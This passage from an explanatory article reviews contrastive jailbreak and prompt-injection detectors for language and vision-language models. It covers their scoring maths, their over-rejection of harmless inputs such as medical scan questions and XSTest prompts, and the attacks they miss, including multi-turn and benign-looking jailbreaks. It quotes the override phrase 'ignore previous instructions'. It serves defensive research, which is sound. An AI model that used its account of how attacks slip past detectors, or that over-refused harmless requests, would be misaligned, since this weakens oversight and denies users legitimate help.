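Here v̄ is the average variance across the 256 numbers, I is the identity matrix, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves towards equal variance in every direction.

### Scoring with KCD

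KCD makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales every compressed representation to length 1, then finds the 50th-nearest benign example and the 50th-nearest malicious one:

s_KCD = ‖z − z₍₅₀₎ benign‖ − ‖z − z₍₅₀₎ malicious‖

If the scan question's 50th-nearest benign example is at a distance of 0.60 and its 50th-nearest malicious example is at 0.85, its score is 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25. For an attack with distances of 0.90 and 0.40, the score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

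Hua and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 100 and found that performance changed little above about 50. But with such a large k, a small group of examples can't determine the score by itself. If the developers had only 20 examples of a new kind of attack, the 50th-nearest malicious example would always come from another kind. The 20 examples could then help mainly by changing the projection.

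Both versions reject an input if its score exceeds a threshold θ. Hua and colleagues choose θ on held-out training data to maximise a weighted combination of F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of benign inputs that pass). This rule doesn't limit the FPR. They suggest an FPR below 1% for real use, which would require a different threshold, usually a higher one.

### How close are the scores to a likelihood ratio?

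The argument that both scores approximate the log-likelihood ratio, log Λ, is sound in outline, but each score omits something that can change decisions.

If the nearest benign and malicious datasets follow normal distributions, at distances D_b and D_m, the log-likelihood ratio is

log Λ = ½(D_b² − D_m²) + ½ log(|Σ_b| / |Σ_m|)

where |Σ| is the determinant of a covariance matrix, which measures how widely a dataset spreads overall. MCD uses D_b − D_m instead. It doesn't square the distances, and it leaves out the determinants.

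In the two-number example, with benign questions centred on (0, 0) and attacks on (4, 0), unsquared distances gave different scores to inputs with the same likelihood ratio. For harmless inputs, the score moves towards 0 as the topic becomes less familiar:

| Harmless input | Position | Λ | Difference of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | (0, 0) | 0.0003 | −4.0 |
| Scan question | (0, 5) | 0.0003 | −1.4 |
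| Question on a stranger topic | (0, 20) | 0.0003 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, the detector passes all three inputs. If the operator lowers the threshold to −1 to catch more attacks, the detector rejects the question on the stranger topic and passes the other two, which brings back some of the one-class detector's bias against unfamiliar inputs. Raising the threshold to 1 would let through an attack at (4, 20), which scores only 0.4, but the detector would still catch the same attack on a familiar topic, at (4, 0), which scores 4.

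Leaving out the determinants can change decisions even at a threshold of 0. Suppose an input is equally far from a benign dataset and a malicious one, but the malicious dataset varies 10% more in each of the 256 directions. MCD gives the input a score of 0. But the input is about 40 billion (1.1²⁵⁶) times as probable under the benign normal distribution as under the malicious one, which spreads its probability over a much larger volume. MCD therefore exaggerates how suspicious an input is when the attacks vary more than the benign examples.

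If each side had only one dataset, the missing determinants would add a constant to log Λ, and the operator could correct for it by shifting the threshold of a squared score. But each side has three, and the constant depends on which dataset is nearest on each side, so no single threshold corrects for every pair. Adding the determinants might not help in practice, because DAN has only 150 examples for 256 directions and its determinant therefore depends heavily on the shrinkage.

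MCD also uses only the nearest dataset of each class, while the full likelihood would sum over all three. This simplification matters much less, since it changes each class's log-likelihood by at most log 3, or about 1.1, if the three datasets have equal weight.

KCD has a different problem. The density around an input is roughly proportional to k / (n × rᵈ), where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, n is the number of stored examples and d is the number of dimensions. With equally many benign and malicious examples, this gives

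log Λ ≈ d × log(r_b / r_m)

The estimate depends on the ratio of the two distances, but KCD uses their difference. Three inputs show the effect:

| Input | r_b | r_m | KCD score | log(r_b / r_m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to known examples | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Far from known examples | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Far, and slightly further from benign ones | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

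The first two inputs have the same KCD score, even though the first has about seven times the log-likelihood ratio. At a threshold of 0, KCD rejects both because r_b exceeds r_m for each. But if the operator raises the threshold to 0.15 to reduce false positives, KCD rejects the third input and passes the first, even though the first is much more likely to be an attack. Raising KCD's threshold can therefore let familiar-looking attacks through while still rejecting harmless unfamiliar inputs.

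Taking logarithms of the distances r_b and r_m doesn't change which is larger, so the difference r_b − r_m and the difference of their logarithms classify inputs identically at a threshold of 0. They can disagree at any other threshold, because taking logarithms can change which of two inputs has the larger difference. Hua and colleagues defend using r_b − r_m by arguing that the logarithm is monotonic, so a score that separates the distances should also separate their logarithms, but this argument holds only at a threshold of 0.

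KCD's scores also depend on the number of stored examples. If an operator adds many benign examples but no malicious ones, the 50th-nearest benign example tends to be closer, so the scores fall. The operator would then need to reset the threshold.

Despite these departures, both scores rank most test inputs well, with average AUROCs of 0.977 for KCD and 0.986 for MCD on LLaVA. Switching to squared distances or logarithms would add almost no run time, but Hua and colleagues don't report trying either. These changes might or might not improve detection, because a more faithful formula doesn't help if the estimated densities are poor.

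### Two autoencoders in place of one

The same idea works with other anomaly scores. In JailDAM-RCS, Hua and colleagues pair JailDAM's benign autoencoder with a second one trained on malicious inputs and use the difference between the reconstruction errors:

s = e_benign(x) − e_malicious(x)

In the test with medical scans, the benign autoencoder's mean error was 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for scan questions. As an invented example, suppose a malicious autoencoder had errors of 0.100 on those attacks and 0.190 on the scan questions. Subtracting these from the benign errors would give the attacks a score of 0.058 and the scan questions −0.024, so a threshold of 0 would separate them. The variant would fail if the malicious autoencoder reconstructed scan questions well.

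The link to the likelihood ratio is weaker here than for MCD or KCD, because reconstruction error has no fixed relation to probability. The comparison is still useful because it keeps JailDAM's CLIP representation but changes the scoring from one class to two. On Hua and colleagues' benchmark, AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915.

### Which parts of RCS matter?

Hua and colleagues also tested RCS with parts removed or replaced. The table gives AUROCs for layer 16 of LLaVA.

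| Version | KCD | MCD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.727 | 0.738 |
| Average of the last five tokens | 0.908 | 0.925 |
| PCA to 256 numbers instead of the projection | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| No projection | 0.961 | 0.950 |
| Projection trained without the dataset term | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| Projection trained without the separation term | 0.880 | 0.906 |

The choice of token makes the biggest difference to AUROC. Averaging over even five tokens reduces it by about six percentage points. Hua and colleagues suggest that the signal of harm is concentrated just before the model answers, and that averaging mixes it with irrelevant context.

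The projection raised KCD's AUROC on InternVL from 0.846 to 0.930 and MCD's by even more, but it helps much less on LLaVA. When either loss term was left out of the projection's training, both detectors did worse than with no projection. The dataset term may preserve features unrelated to harm, but removing it doesn't solve that problem.

Hua and colleagues weighted the separation term five times as heavily as the dataset term, the ratio that performed best in their comparison. The results of that comparison are close to their main test results, which suggests that they tuned the weights on the test data. If so, the reported performance is slightly overstated.

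They also tried using the k-means algorithm to divide each class into one to eight clusters, instead of using one cluster per dataset. Eight benign clusters and one malicious cluster gave the best F1, 0.922 compared with 0.912 for the original method. They kept the original method because choosing clusters by test performance would leak information from the test set.

This result gives little reason to prefer either design. The gain of about one percentage point is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (1.9 points for MCD's F1), and AUROC barely changed. For the same reasons, the result is only weak evidence against the concern that a single broad malicious cluster would bring back over-rejection.

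### Training runs and running costs

Training the same detector twice can produce noticeably different filters. Hua and colleagues trained each detector 20 times with different random seeds. On layer 16 of LLaVA, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 percentage points for MCD's AUROC and 5.2 points for its false positive rate (FPR). For KCD, the figures were 0.9 and 6.1 points. MCD ranks inputs almost equally well in every run, so most of the variation in its FPR must come from where the threshold falls among the scores.

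Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to training a projection with about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples, and they expect more data to reduce the variation. A developer could also train several projections and average their scores. Setting the threshold on a larger and more varied set of benign inputs should help with the false positive rate in particular.

Once trained, the detectors take little time or memory to run. KCD adds about 4% to the time LLaVA takes to read a request and MCD adds about 5.5%, mostly because of the projection. The detector's components use less than 0.015 GB of memory at their peak.

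The more serious practical limitation is that RCS has to read hidden states while the model processes a request. The company that runs the model can do this, but a customer who reaches it only through an outside interface can't. A detector built for one model also won't transfer directly to another, because the two models' hidden states encode inputs differently. After a major update to the model, the developers would probably have to retrain the projection and perhaps choose a new layer.

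Hua and colleagues argue that access to hidden states is essential, because classifiers using representations from FLAVA, a separate model, had AUROCs of only about 0.6. But they also changed the classifiers, using k-means and logistic regression with FLAVA instead of MCD and KCD. Hidden states seem to improve detection, but a contrastive detector can work without them. JailDAM-RCS, which doesn't use them, reached an AUROC of 0.915.

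### Selecting the numbers that cause a jailbreak

Another detector keeps a small selection of the numbers in the hidden states instead of compressing all of them. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, call these numbers JailNeurons, because switching them off makes a model more likely to refuse a jailbreak that had worked. Their detector, JDJN, looks for them with a mask m that has one value between 0 and 1 for each number in a layer's output o. The masked output is

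(1 − m) ⊙ o

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. A mask value of 0 leaves a number unchanged and a value of 1 removes it. For successful jailbreaks, training adjusts the mask to minimise

λ‖m‖₁ + cross-entropy(model's output, "Sorry")

The first part penalises the mask for removing too many numbers, and the second part is small when the masked model starts its answer with "Sorry". Training therefore favours a small set of numbers whose removal brings back the refusal. With the usual setting of λ, this set contains fewer than 2% of the numbers.

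Gan and colleagues tested the effect of these numbers by switching them off in 500 successful attacks. On two models, the probability of "Sorry" rose from about 0 to between 0.20 and 0.46, depending on the model and layer. Switching off five times as many randomly chosen numbers never raised it above 0.005.

JDJN collects the selected numbers from every third or fifth layer, depending on the model, and passes them to a linear support vector machine. This classifier learns from benign examples and jailbreaks, and its score is a weighted sum:

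s = w · z + b

JDJN scores an input with a linear classifier, whereas MCD and KCD measure how far the input is from known examples. In the two-number example, the classifier could reproduce the log-likelihood ratio exactly by giving intent a weight of 4 and topic a weight of 0, with b = −8. The scan question's unfamiliar topic would then have no effect on its score. But the classifier has to learn those weights from its training data, and it can also give a large weight to a feature that merely accompanies attacks.

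Gan and colleagues trained JDJN on image-based attacks and text-only benign prompts, and it wrongly flagged between 20% and 29% of the harmless inputs from four collections with images. When the benign training examples came from MM-Vet, which contains images, it wrongly flagged at most 2.2% on the collections they tested. This supports the concern about RCS's training data, where images are also more common among attacks, though the imbalance is smaller.

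The selection of numbers also matters. A version that used PCA instead flagged 63% of ordinary text prompts, compared with 1.9% for JDJN. Using several layers may also help. In a preliminary test on Janus-Pro, a vision-language model, single-layer classifiers were almost perfect on familiar data, but each fell below 80% accuracy on at least one of the six test collections.

JDJN has stricter requirements than RCS. Its developers need jailbreaks that worked on the protected model, as well as the model's gradients to train the mask. The choice of refusal word also affects accuracy. When Gan and colleagues replaced "Sorry" with "Unfortunately", accuracy on ordinary text prompts fell from 0.956 to 0.722.

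Neither detector's standard training data include a set of harmless prompts deliberately written to resemble attacks. RCS's training data, for instance, label all DAN prompts as malicious and include no benign dataset that imitates their style. This gives the detector little basis for distinguishing style from intent, so it may reject a harmless role-play request that resembles a DAN prompt.

### Contrastive training of the model itself

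Developers can train the protected model itself, rather than a separate filter, on harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR) before safety training. It uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 that only sound toxic, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A contrastive loss pushes the two groups apart in the hidden states of a middle layer, concentrating on the pairs that the model represents most similarly, while the later layers stay fixed. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse toxic prompts, with less effect on the harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, DCR raised the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. These figures measure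 the model's own refusals, not a filter's rejections. Unlike a separate filter, DCR also changes how the model answers other requests. When GPT-4o mini compared answers from the same model with and without DCR, the answers with DCR won 45.8% of the time.

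## Do contrastive detectors reject fewer harmless inputs?

Hua and colleagues compared a one-class filter with a contrastive version of it. The contrastive version caught far more attacks but rejected only slightly fewer harmless inputs. Their main detectors, KCD and MCD, rank inputs even more accurately, but at the published thresholds they still reject between 10% and 25% of the harmless test inputs, depending on the detector, the model and the layer.

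### The benchmark

None of the benign collections among RCS's 2,000 training examples appears in the test.

| Class | Test collection | Input | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | XSTest | Text | 250 |
| Benign | FigTxt | Text | 300 |
| Benign | VizWiz | Text and image | 450 |
| Malicious | XSTest | Text | 200 |
| Malicious | FigTxt | Text | 350 |
| Malicious | VAE, adversarially altered images | Text and image | 200 |
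| Malicious | JailBreakV-28K, FigStep attacks only | Text and image | 150 |

XSTest's harmless prompts sound dangerous, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The listed items add up to 1,000 benign and 900 malicious inputs, but Hua and colleagues describe the split as even. Their F1 scores fit an even split better, so the numbers they used may differ slightly from the list.

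This is a much better test of over-rejection than JailDAM's original one, whose benign questions came from the same source as the training data. XSTest and FigTxt also contain both harmless and harmful prompts, so a detector can't do well on them just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. It could still do well that way on inputs with images, because every VizWiz question is benign and every other image input is an attack.

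The benign collections are new to the detector, but their subjects are mostly ordinary. None covers a specialised field such as medical scans, so the benchmark tests moderately unfamiliar inputs.

### One filter, with and without malicious examples

The main difference between JailDAM-RCS and the one-class JailDAM is that JailDAM-RCS has a second autoencoder, trained on malicious inputs. Comparing the two therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of training on attacks.

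| Measure | JailDAM, one class | JailDAM-RCS, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.789 | 0.915 |
| Attacks caught (TPR) | 70.6% | 93.4% |
| Benign inputs rejected (FPR) | 27.1% | 24.4% |

The contrastive version rejected 27 fewer of every 1,000 harmless inputs, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. That difference could be partly chance. Hua and colleagues give one figure for each version and don't report the spread across training runs, and the false positive rates of KCD and MCD on LLaVA's layer 16 varied by more than 5 percentage points from run to run.

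The two filters also operate at different points, which hides most of the improvement. Lowering a threshold catches more attacks and rejects more benign inputs, so a fair comparison of FPRs needs equal TPRs. The paper doesn't give one, but a simple model provides a rough estimate. Suppose each filter's scores follow two normal distributions with the same spread, one for benign inputs and one for attacks. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

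d = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p below it. For JailDAM, d is 0.54 + 0.61, or 1.15. For JailDAM-RCS, it is 1.51 + 0.69, or 2.20. With these values, the FPR at any other TPR follows.

| | FPR when the filter catches 70.6% of attacks | FPR when it catches 93.4% |
|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 27.1% (published) | about 64% (estimated) |
| JailDAM-RCS | about 5% (estimated) | 24.4% (published) |

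On this estimate, learning from attacks would cut false positives by well over half at either TPR. Estimating d from JailDAM-RCS's AUROC instead gives a less favourable FPR of about 8% in the lower left cell. The numbers depend on the assumed shape of the scores, but at the published threshold, most of the benefit of the better ranking was clearly in catching more attacks.

The method's design doesn't limit the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags as unsafe. Hua and colleagues treat any positive difference between the two autoencoders' errors as a sign of an unsafe input, however many harmless inputs also produce one.

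### KCD and MCD

Hua and colleagues tested KCD and MCD on three layers in each of three models. The table gives the range across the layers, and each result is an average over 20 training runs.

| Model | Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | KCD | 0.964–0.977 | 94.1–95.3% | 10.1–16.6% |
| LLaVA | MCD | 0.974–0.986 | 95.5–97.2% | 15.2–20.3% |
| Qwen | KCD | 0.961–0.963 | 96.1–97.2% | 17.8–22.5% |
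| Qwen | MCD | 0.971–0.981 | 94.9–98.2% | 24.2–25.2% |
| InternVL | KCD | 0.925–0.930 | 97.0–97.6% | 15.5–21.6% |
| InternVL | MCD | 0.950–0.962 | 95.2–97.5% | 17.0–20.1% |

On layer 16 of LLaVA, KCD rejected 10.1% of benign inputs and MCD rejected 15.2%. HiddenDetect, the strongest existing detector on that model, rejected 16.8% and caught 79.9% of attacks. The contrastive detectors consistently caught more attacks than HiddenDetect, but whether they rejected fewer harmless inputs depended on the layer. At layers 14 and 15, MCD rejected more of them than HiddenDetect did. HiddenDetect also uses unsafe inputs to choose its layers, so this comparison provides little evidence about one-class detection.

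On Qwen, another vision-language model, MCD rejected about a quarter of the benign inputs, close to the one-class JailDAM's 27.1%. But it caught at least 94.9% of attacks, compared with JailDAM's 70.6%. Some InternVL results are inconsistent. HiddenDetect's published TPR and FPR imply an accuracy of about 56%, but the table gives 62.5%, so small differences on that model are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

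Training a detector on attacks doesn't guarantee that it will reject few harmless inputs. Hua and colleagues also trained two standard classifiers on the same labelled examples, using FLAVA's representations instead of the protected model's hidden states. One rejected 72.9% of harmless inputs, while the other rejected 18.0% but caught only 37.6% of attacks.

Detectors can also produce false positives for reasons unrelated to distance or training data. JailGuard, for example, flags an input if the model's answers to altered versions of it differ too much. One VizWiz user asked for the text in a blurry CAPTCHA. The model read different letters each time, so JailGuard classified the harmless request as an attack.

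### Why an AUROC of 0.986 can come with an FPR of 15%

In the normal model above, an AUROC of 0.986 corresponds to benign and malicious scores about 3.1 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would reject about 6% of benign inputs and catch about 94% of attacks. MCD's published threshold rejects 15.2% and catches 97.2%, so it is probably too low, even for a test that counts both kinds of error equally.

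The choice of threshold likely explains this. Hua and colleagues set it using held-out examples from the training collections, so the benign examples again come from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and MM-Vet. If unfamiliar harmless inputs score somewhat higher than these but lower than most attacks, the detector can still rank inputs well while rejecting many of the unfamiliar harmless ones. A contrastive detector therefore has a milder form of the one-class detector's problem, because a threshold set on familiar inputs may not suit new ones.

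The variation between training runs supports this account. In the best of the 20 runs, MCD's FPR on layer 16 was only 2.8%, although its AUROC hardly changed from run to run. Setting the threshold better could therefore remove many false positives without changing the score. But developers can't count on getting the best run, because they would need labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs to recognise it.

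Developers also can't tell from the average FPR which harmless inputs MCD rejects. A rate of 15.2% is about 152 of the 1,000 benign test inputs. If all of them were XSTest prompts, MCD would have rejected 61% of the harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. If all were VizWiz questions, it would have rejected 34% of those. Developers would need to add harmless training examples that resemble attacks in the first case and more harmless images in the second.

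### Missing comparisons

The medical scan questions gave the clearest evidence of JailDAM's over-rejection, but Hua and colleagues don't report what share of them JailDAM-RCS, KCD or MCD would reject. Their argument that a contrastive score separates malicious intent from mere unfamiliarity therefore remains untested on the example that motivated it. Most of the training examples with images are attacks, which gives some reason to doubt that the argument holds for these questions.

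A second gap concerns one-class detectors that use hidden states. The simple Mahalanobis detector, fitted to LLaVA's hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.994 on JailDAM's easy test, but Hua and colleagues didn't run it on the harder benchmark. Every version in their ablation tests uses both classes. The improvement from JailDAM's 0.789 to MCD's 0.986 therefore combines a change of representation, a trained projection and a contrastive score.

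MCD has not been tested against a one-class score on the same representation, so nobody can tell how much of its result depends on the contrastive score. The test would be easy to run, because dropping the distance to the nearest malicious dataset from MCD's score would turn it into a one-class score. That score would probably do worse than 0.994, since Hua and colleagues' plots show benign and malicious inputs overlapping much more once all the datasets are included.

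The JailDAM baseline also seems to differ from the original. Nian and colleagues' autoencoder reconstructs an input's attention scores over a list of harmful concepts. Hua and colleagues describe their benchmark version as a faithful reproduction, but its autoencoder takes the CLIP representations directly, with 768 numbers for the text and 768 for the image. They don't mention the concepts or the memory bank updates when describing this version. In the medical scan experiment, however, they say the autoencoder reconstructs attention features, so "JailDAM" may refer to different filters in the two tests.

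Comparing JailDAM with JailDAM-RCS is still useful because both use the same kind of autoencoder and the same input. But Nian and colleagues' own filter may not have the same false positive rate of 27.1%.

### What these rates would mean in use

Suppose a service receives a million inputs and one in a thousand is an attack. The published benchmark rates, using layer 16 of LLaVA for KCD and MCD, would give the following results.

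| Detector | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | Harmless inputs rejected, of 999,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 706 | 270,729 | 0.26% |
| JailDAM-RCS | 934 | 243,756 | 0.38% |
| KCD | 941 | 100,899 | 0.92% |
| MCD | 972 | 151,848 | 0.64% |

MCD would reject about 156 harmless inputs for every attack it caught. A quarter of the benign test inputs are XSTest prompts, which were written to provoke false alarms. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such prompts, so its FPR would probably be lower. Even so, the published thresholds are unsuitable for a public chatbot that blocks every flagged input.

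For real use, Hua and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold, with an FPR below 1%, but they don't publish the TPR there. If the scores followed the normal model, the AUROCs would imply these TPRs at an FPR of 1%:

| Detector | Estimated TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| JailDAM | 12% |
| JailDAM-RCS | 35% |
| KCD | 69% |
| MCD | 78% |

Contrastive scoring looks more valuable here than in the published FPRs, because MCD would catch nearly three times as many attacks as JailDAM. But MCD would miss more than a fifth of attacks, compared with about 3% at its published threshold. Its precision would rise only to about 7%, and it would still reject 9,990 harmless inputs per million inputs.

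The estimate of 78% depends on how the scores are distributed. The AUROC alone is consistent with a TPR of zero at an FPR of 1%, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), also published, rules that out. AUPRC is the average precision as the threshold falls far enough to catch every attack. If 1% of benign inputs scored above all the attacks, AUPRC could be at most about 0.95 on a balanced test. MCD's AUPRC is 0.988, which implies a TPR of at least roughly 28% at that FPR. The TPR also can't exceed 97.2%, which MCD reaches at a lower threshold. The published results therefore don't show whether the suggestion would work well or badly.

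The 1% would also hold only for inputs like those on which the operator measured it.

### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

A detector that learns from attacks can also over-reject in a different way, by associating certain words or formats with attacks and then rejecting harmless inputs that contain them. The best measurements of this problem come from prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input to make it abandon its assigned task. A typical injection tells the model to "ignore previous instructions", so a detector may also reject a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in code.

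In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject from such cases. They ranked words by frequency in a benign collection and in a collection of attacks, and listed those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences using one, two or three of the remaining words. After further checks by the model and by people, the test had 339 prompts, 113 for each number of words.

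The InjecGuard paper introduces a guard model of the same name. Guard models are small text classifiers that screen inputs. The paper tests several existing ones on NotInject, on ordinary benign inputs and on attacks. It also tests three larger language models, GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 2, prompted to do the same job.

| Detector | Ordinary benign inputs rejected | NotInject prompts rejected | Attacks caught |
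|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama 2 | 39.0% | 23.6% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard's result is the most extreme, but it is weak evidence about trigger words because the model also rejects most ordinary inputs. ProtectAIv2 is better evidence because it rejects NotInject prompts about three times as often as ordinary ones. Li and Liu examined how ProtectAIv2 processed the question about the code warning and found that it gave the word "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence.

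Adding attack data made Li and Liu's detector reject more of the harmless prompts in NotInject. They first trained the model on 20 public datasets, then added injections in 17 underrepresented formats, such as emails and spreadsheets. The rejection rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%, even though the model caught more attacks (76.0%, up from 70.2%) and accepted more ordinary benign inputs. Testing only on ordinary benign inputs would have missed the increase in false rejections.

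To reduce these false rejections, the developers first give the trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o mini then writes 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and the developers retrain the model from scratch with these included. Retraining reduced the share of NotInject prompts rejected to 12.7% and slightly increased the share of attacks caught. Fine-tuning the existing model on the new sentences only lowered the rejection rate to 31.9%. A standard method for reducing reliance on such shortcuts lowered it to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell by about 10 percentage points.

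The gain may be smaller on prompts that people write. Li and Liu used the same language model and the same kind of instruction to generate the new training sentences and the NotInject prompts, so the two sets probably share a style. They also warn that NotInject may understate over-rejection in specialised fields such as healthcare. The peer-reviewed version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the model and reports a similar overall improvement over the best existing one.

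These guard models are classifiers and don't compare distances, but KCD and MCD could make the same mistake with harmless role-play requests, because their training data contain role-play attacks but no benign dataset in the same style. Adding harmless role-play prompts to the benign examples would address this. A one-class filter could use the same prompts, but it would then be more likely to accept attacks written in that style, as happened when Zhang and colleagues added pseudo-malicious prompts to existing detectors. A contrastive detector can also compare these prompts with malicious examples, which may limit how many more attacks it accepts.

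### Refusal rates on real traffic

The lowest published rates of rejecting harmless inputs at large scale come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models and simpler classifiers trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples. Their results show what learning from both classes can achieve, but not that RCS would achieve it, because they aren't distance scores like KCD and MCD.

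*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system. Its developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and a language model generates training examples for each. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted topics include high-school chemistry. The harmless examples therefore cover the subjects most easily confused with attacks. The paper describes specifying permitted topics as essential for limiting over-refusal. Outside contractors supply more harmless inputs.

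An early prototype of the classifiers was hard to break but refused far too many requests. With the improved version, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The improved version raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system, which Anthropic measured by running the classifiers alongside real traffic. The first classifier is a linear probe on the model's hidden states. Training averages the probe's output over several neighbouring tokens, so that one misleading token is less likely to flag a whole conversation. Anything the probe flags goes to a stronger check instead of being refused. An earlier two-stage version without the probe sent about 10% of traffic to the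 second stage, which would have been too high a refusal rate for a single filter.

The developers also set thresholds differently from Hua and colleagues, who chose theirs by F1 score on balanced training data. For the earlier systems in the 2026 paper, the developers calibrated the classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Unlike choosing by F1 score, this controls the refusal rate on varied, mostly harmless traffic.

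The 0.05% can't be compared directly with MCD's 15.2%. Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower target than jailbreaks in general, and most Claude.ai conversations are unrelated to those subjects. MCD was tested on a much harder set of benign inputs. Anthropic also measured its own product, and its rate is an average over all users, so the refusal rate could be much higher among toxicologists, for example.

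## Which attacks do contrastive detectors miss?

Contrastive detectors tend to miss attacks that look more like harmless requests than like the attacks in their training data. In the two-number example, where the first number is intent and the second is topic, familiar benign questions centre on (0, 0) and known attacks on (4, 0). A new attack might land at (−4, 0), perhaps because it surrounds a harmful request with unusually strong signs of a harmless purpose. It is 4 from the benign centre, so a one-class detector with a threshold of 3 rejects it. But it is 8 from the known attacks, so its contrastive score is 4 − 8 = −4, the same as a typical familiar question's, and a filter with a threshold of 0 passes it.

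Using the likelihood ratio itself wouldn't help, because the ratio for this attack is e^(−24), far lower than the e^(−8) of a typical harmless question. The formula is correct for the attacks the developer collected, but this one comes from a different distribution.

Other new attacks give different results. The table compares the one-class detector with the best contrastive rule for this example, which rejects any input with an intent above 2.29. Both reject 1.1% of familiar benign questions. Each group of new attacks has the same spread as those questions.

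| New attacks | Centre | Caught by one-class detector | Caught by contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually harmless in appearance | (−4, 0) | 87% | almost none |
| Unfamiliar topic, no known sign of harm | (0, 5) | 98% | 1.1% |
| Close to ordinary requests | (1, 0) | 4% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar topic, known signs of harm | (4, 5) | over 99% | 96% |

The attacks at (0, 5) show the trade-off most clearly, because the representation centres the harmless chest scan questions there too. Neither detector can separate the two groups. The one-class detector rejects 98% of both, while the contrastive rule passes about 99% of both. A developer who wants the filter to pass unfamiliar harmless inputs has to accept that it will also pass unfamiliar attacks that lack the signs of known ones.

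### Attacks spread over several turns

The clearest published failure involves SafeMTData, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks in which the requests seem harmless but the conversation gradually moves towards a harmful goal. Hua and colleagues added between 0 and 50 SafeMTData examples to the detectors' training data and tested the detectors on 100 other examples, repeating each set-up five times.

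Without any examples of the new attacks, the detectors classified only 11.2% of them correctly. Hua and colleagues don't say which detector or model this figure describes, but KCD and MCD each failed on both LLaVA and Qwen. On LLaVA's best layer, KCD rejected 10.1% of harmless inputs and MCD rejected 15.2%, so the detectors flagged the new attacks about as often as harmless requests.

Accuracy rose sharply with just 5 to 10 examples, and the detectors still worked well on the original test data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the detectors learned. Hua and colleagues don't describe a matching set of harmless multi-turn conversations. A detector that treated every long conversation as an attack would score perfectly on the 100 new test items, and the original test data might not expose the mistake.

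A one-class detector might not have caught these attacks either. Hua and colleagues say the attacks were missed because they were close to benign data, and such attacks correspond to the group at (1, 0) in the table. The one-class detector does slightly worse than the contrastive rule on that group, because an attack close to the benign examples has a low anomaly score. The SafeMTData test therefore shows that contrastive detectors can miss a new attack, but not that they miss more than one-class detectors do. Testing that would require running both on the same new attacks, including some that lie far from all the training data.

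### How many examples does a new attack require?

Hua and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the rapid improvement. They treat each kind of attack as a cluster and ask how many examples a developer needs to estimate MCD's score accurately. Their bound is

n ≥ C × (r + 1) / ε² × log(2K / δ)

Here n is the number of examples from each cluster, r is roughly the number of directions in which the cluster varies, and ε is the largest acceptable error in the score. K is the number of malicious clusters, δ is the acceptable chance of an error above ε, and C is a constant that depends on the data.

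Assuming one cluster that varies in two directions, an error of at most 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the number of examples is 3 / 0.25 × log 40, or about 44, multiplied by C. If C were 1, the developer would need about 44 examples. Performance in the experiment levelled off at 5 to 15 examples, which would fit a C of about 0.1 to 0.3.

But Hua and colleagues inferred the range for C from the result that the bound is supposed to explain, rather than measuring C directly. They say that only the form of the bound should be taken literally. They also assumed the value of r. If the attacks varied in 20 directions instead of two, the same range for C would give 31 to 93 examples.

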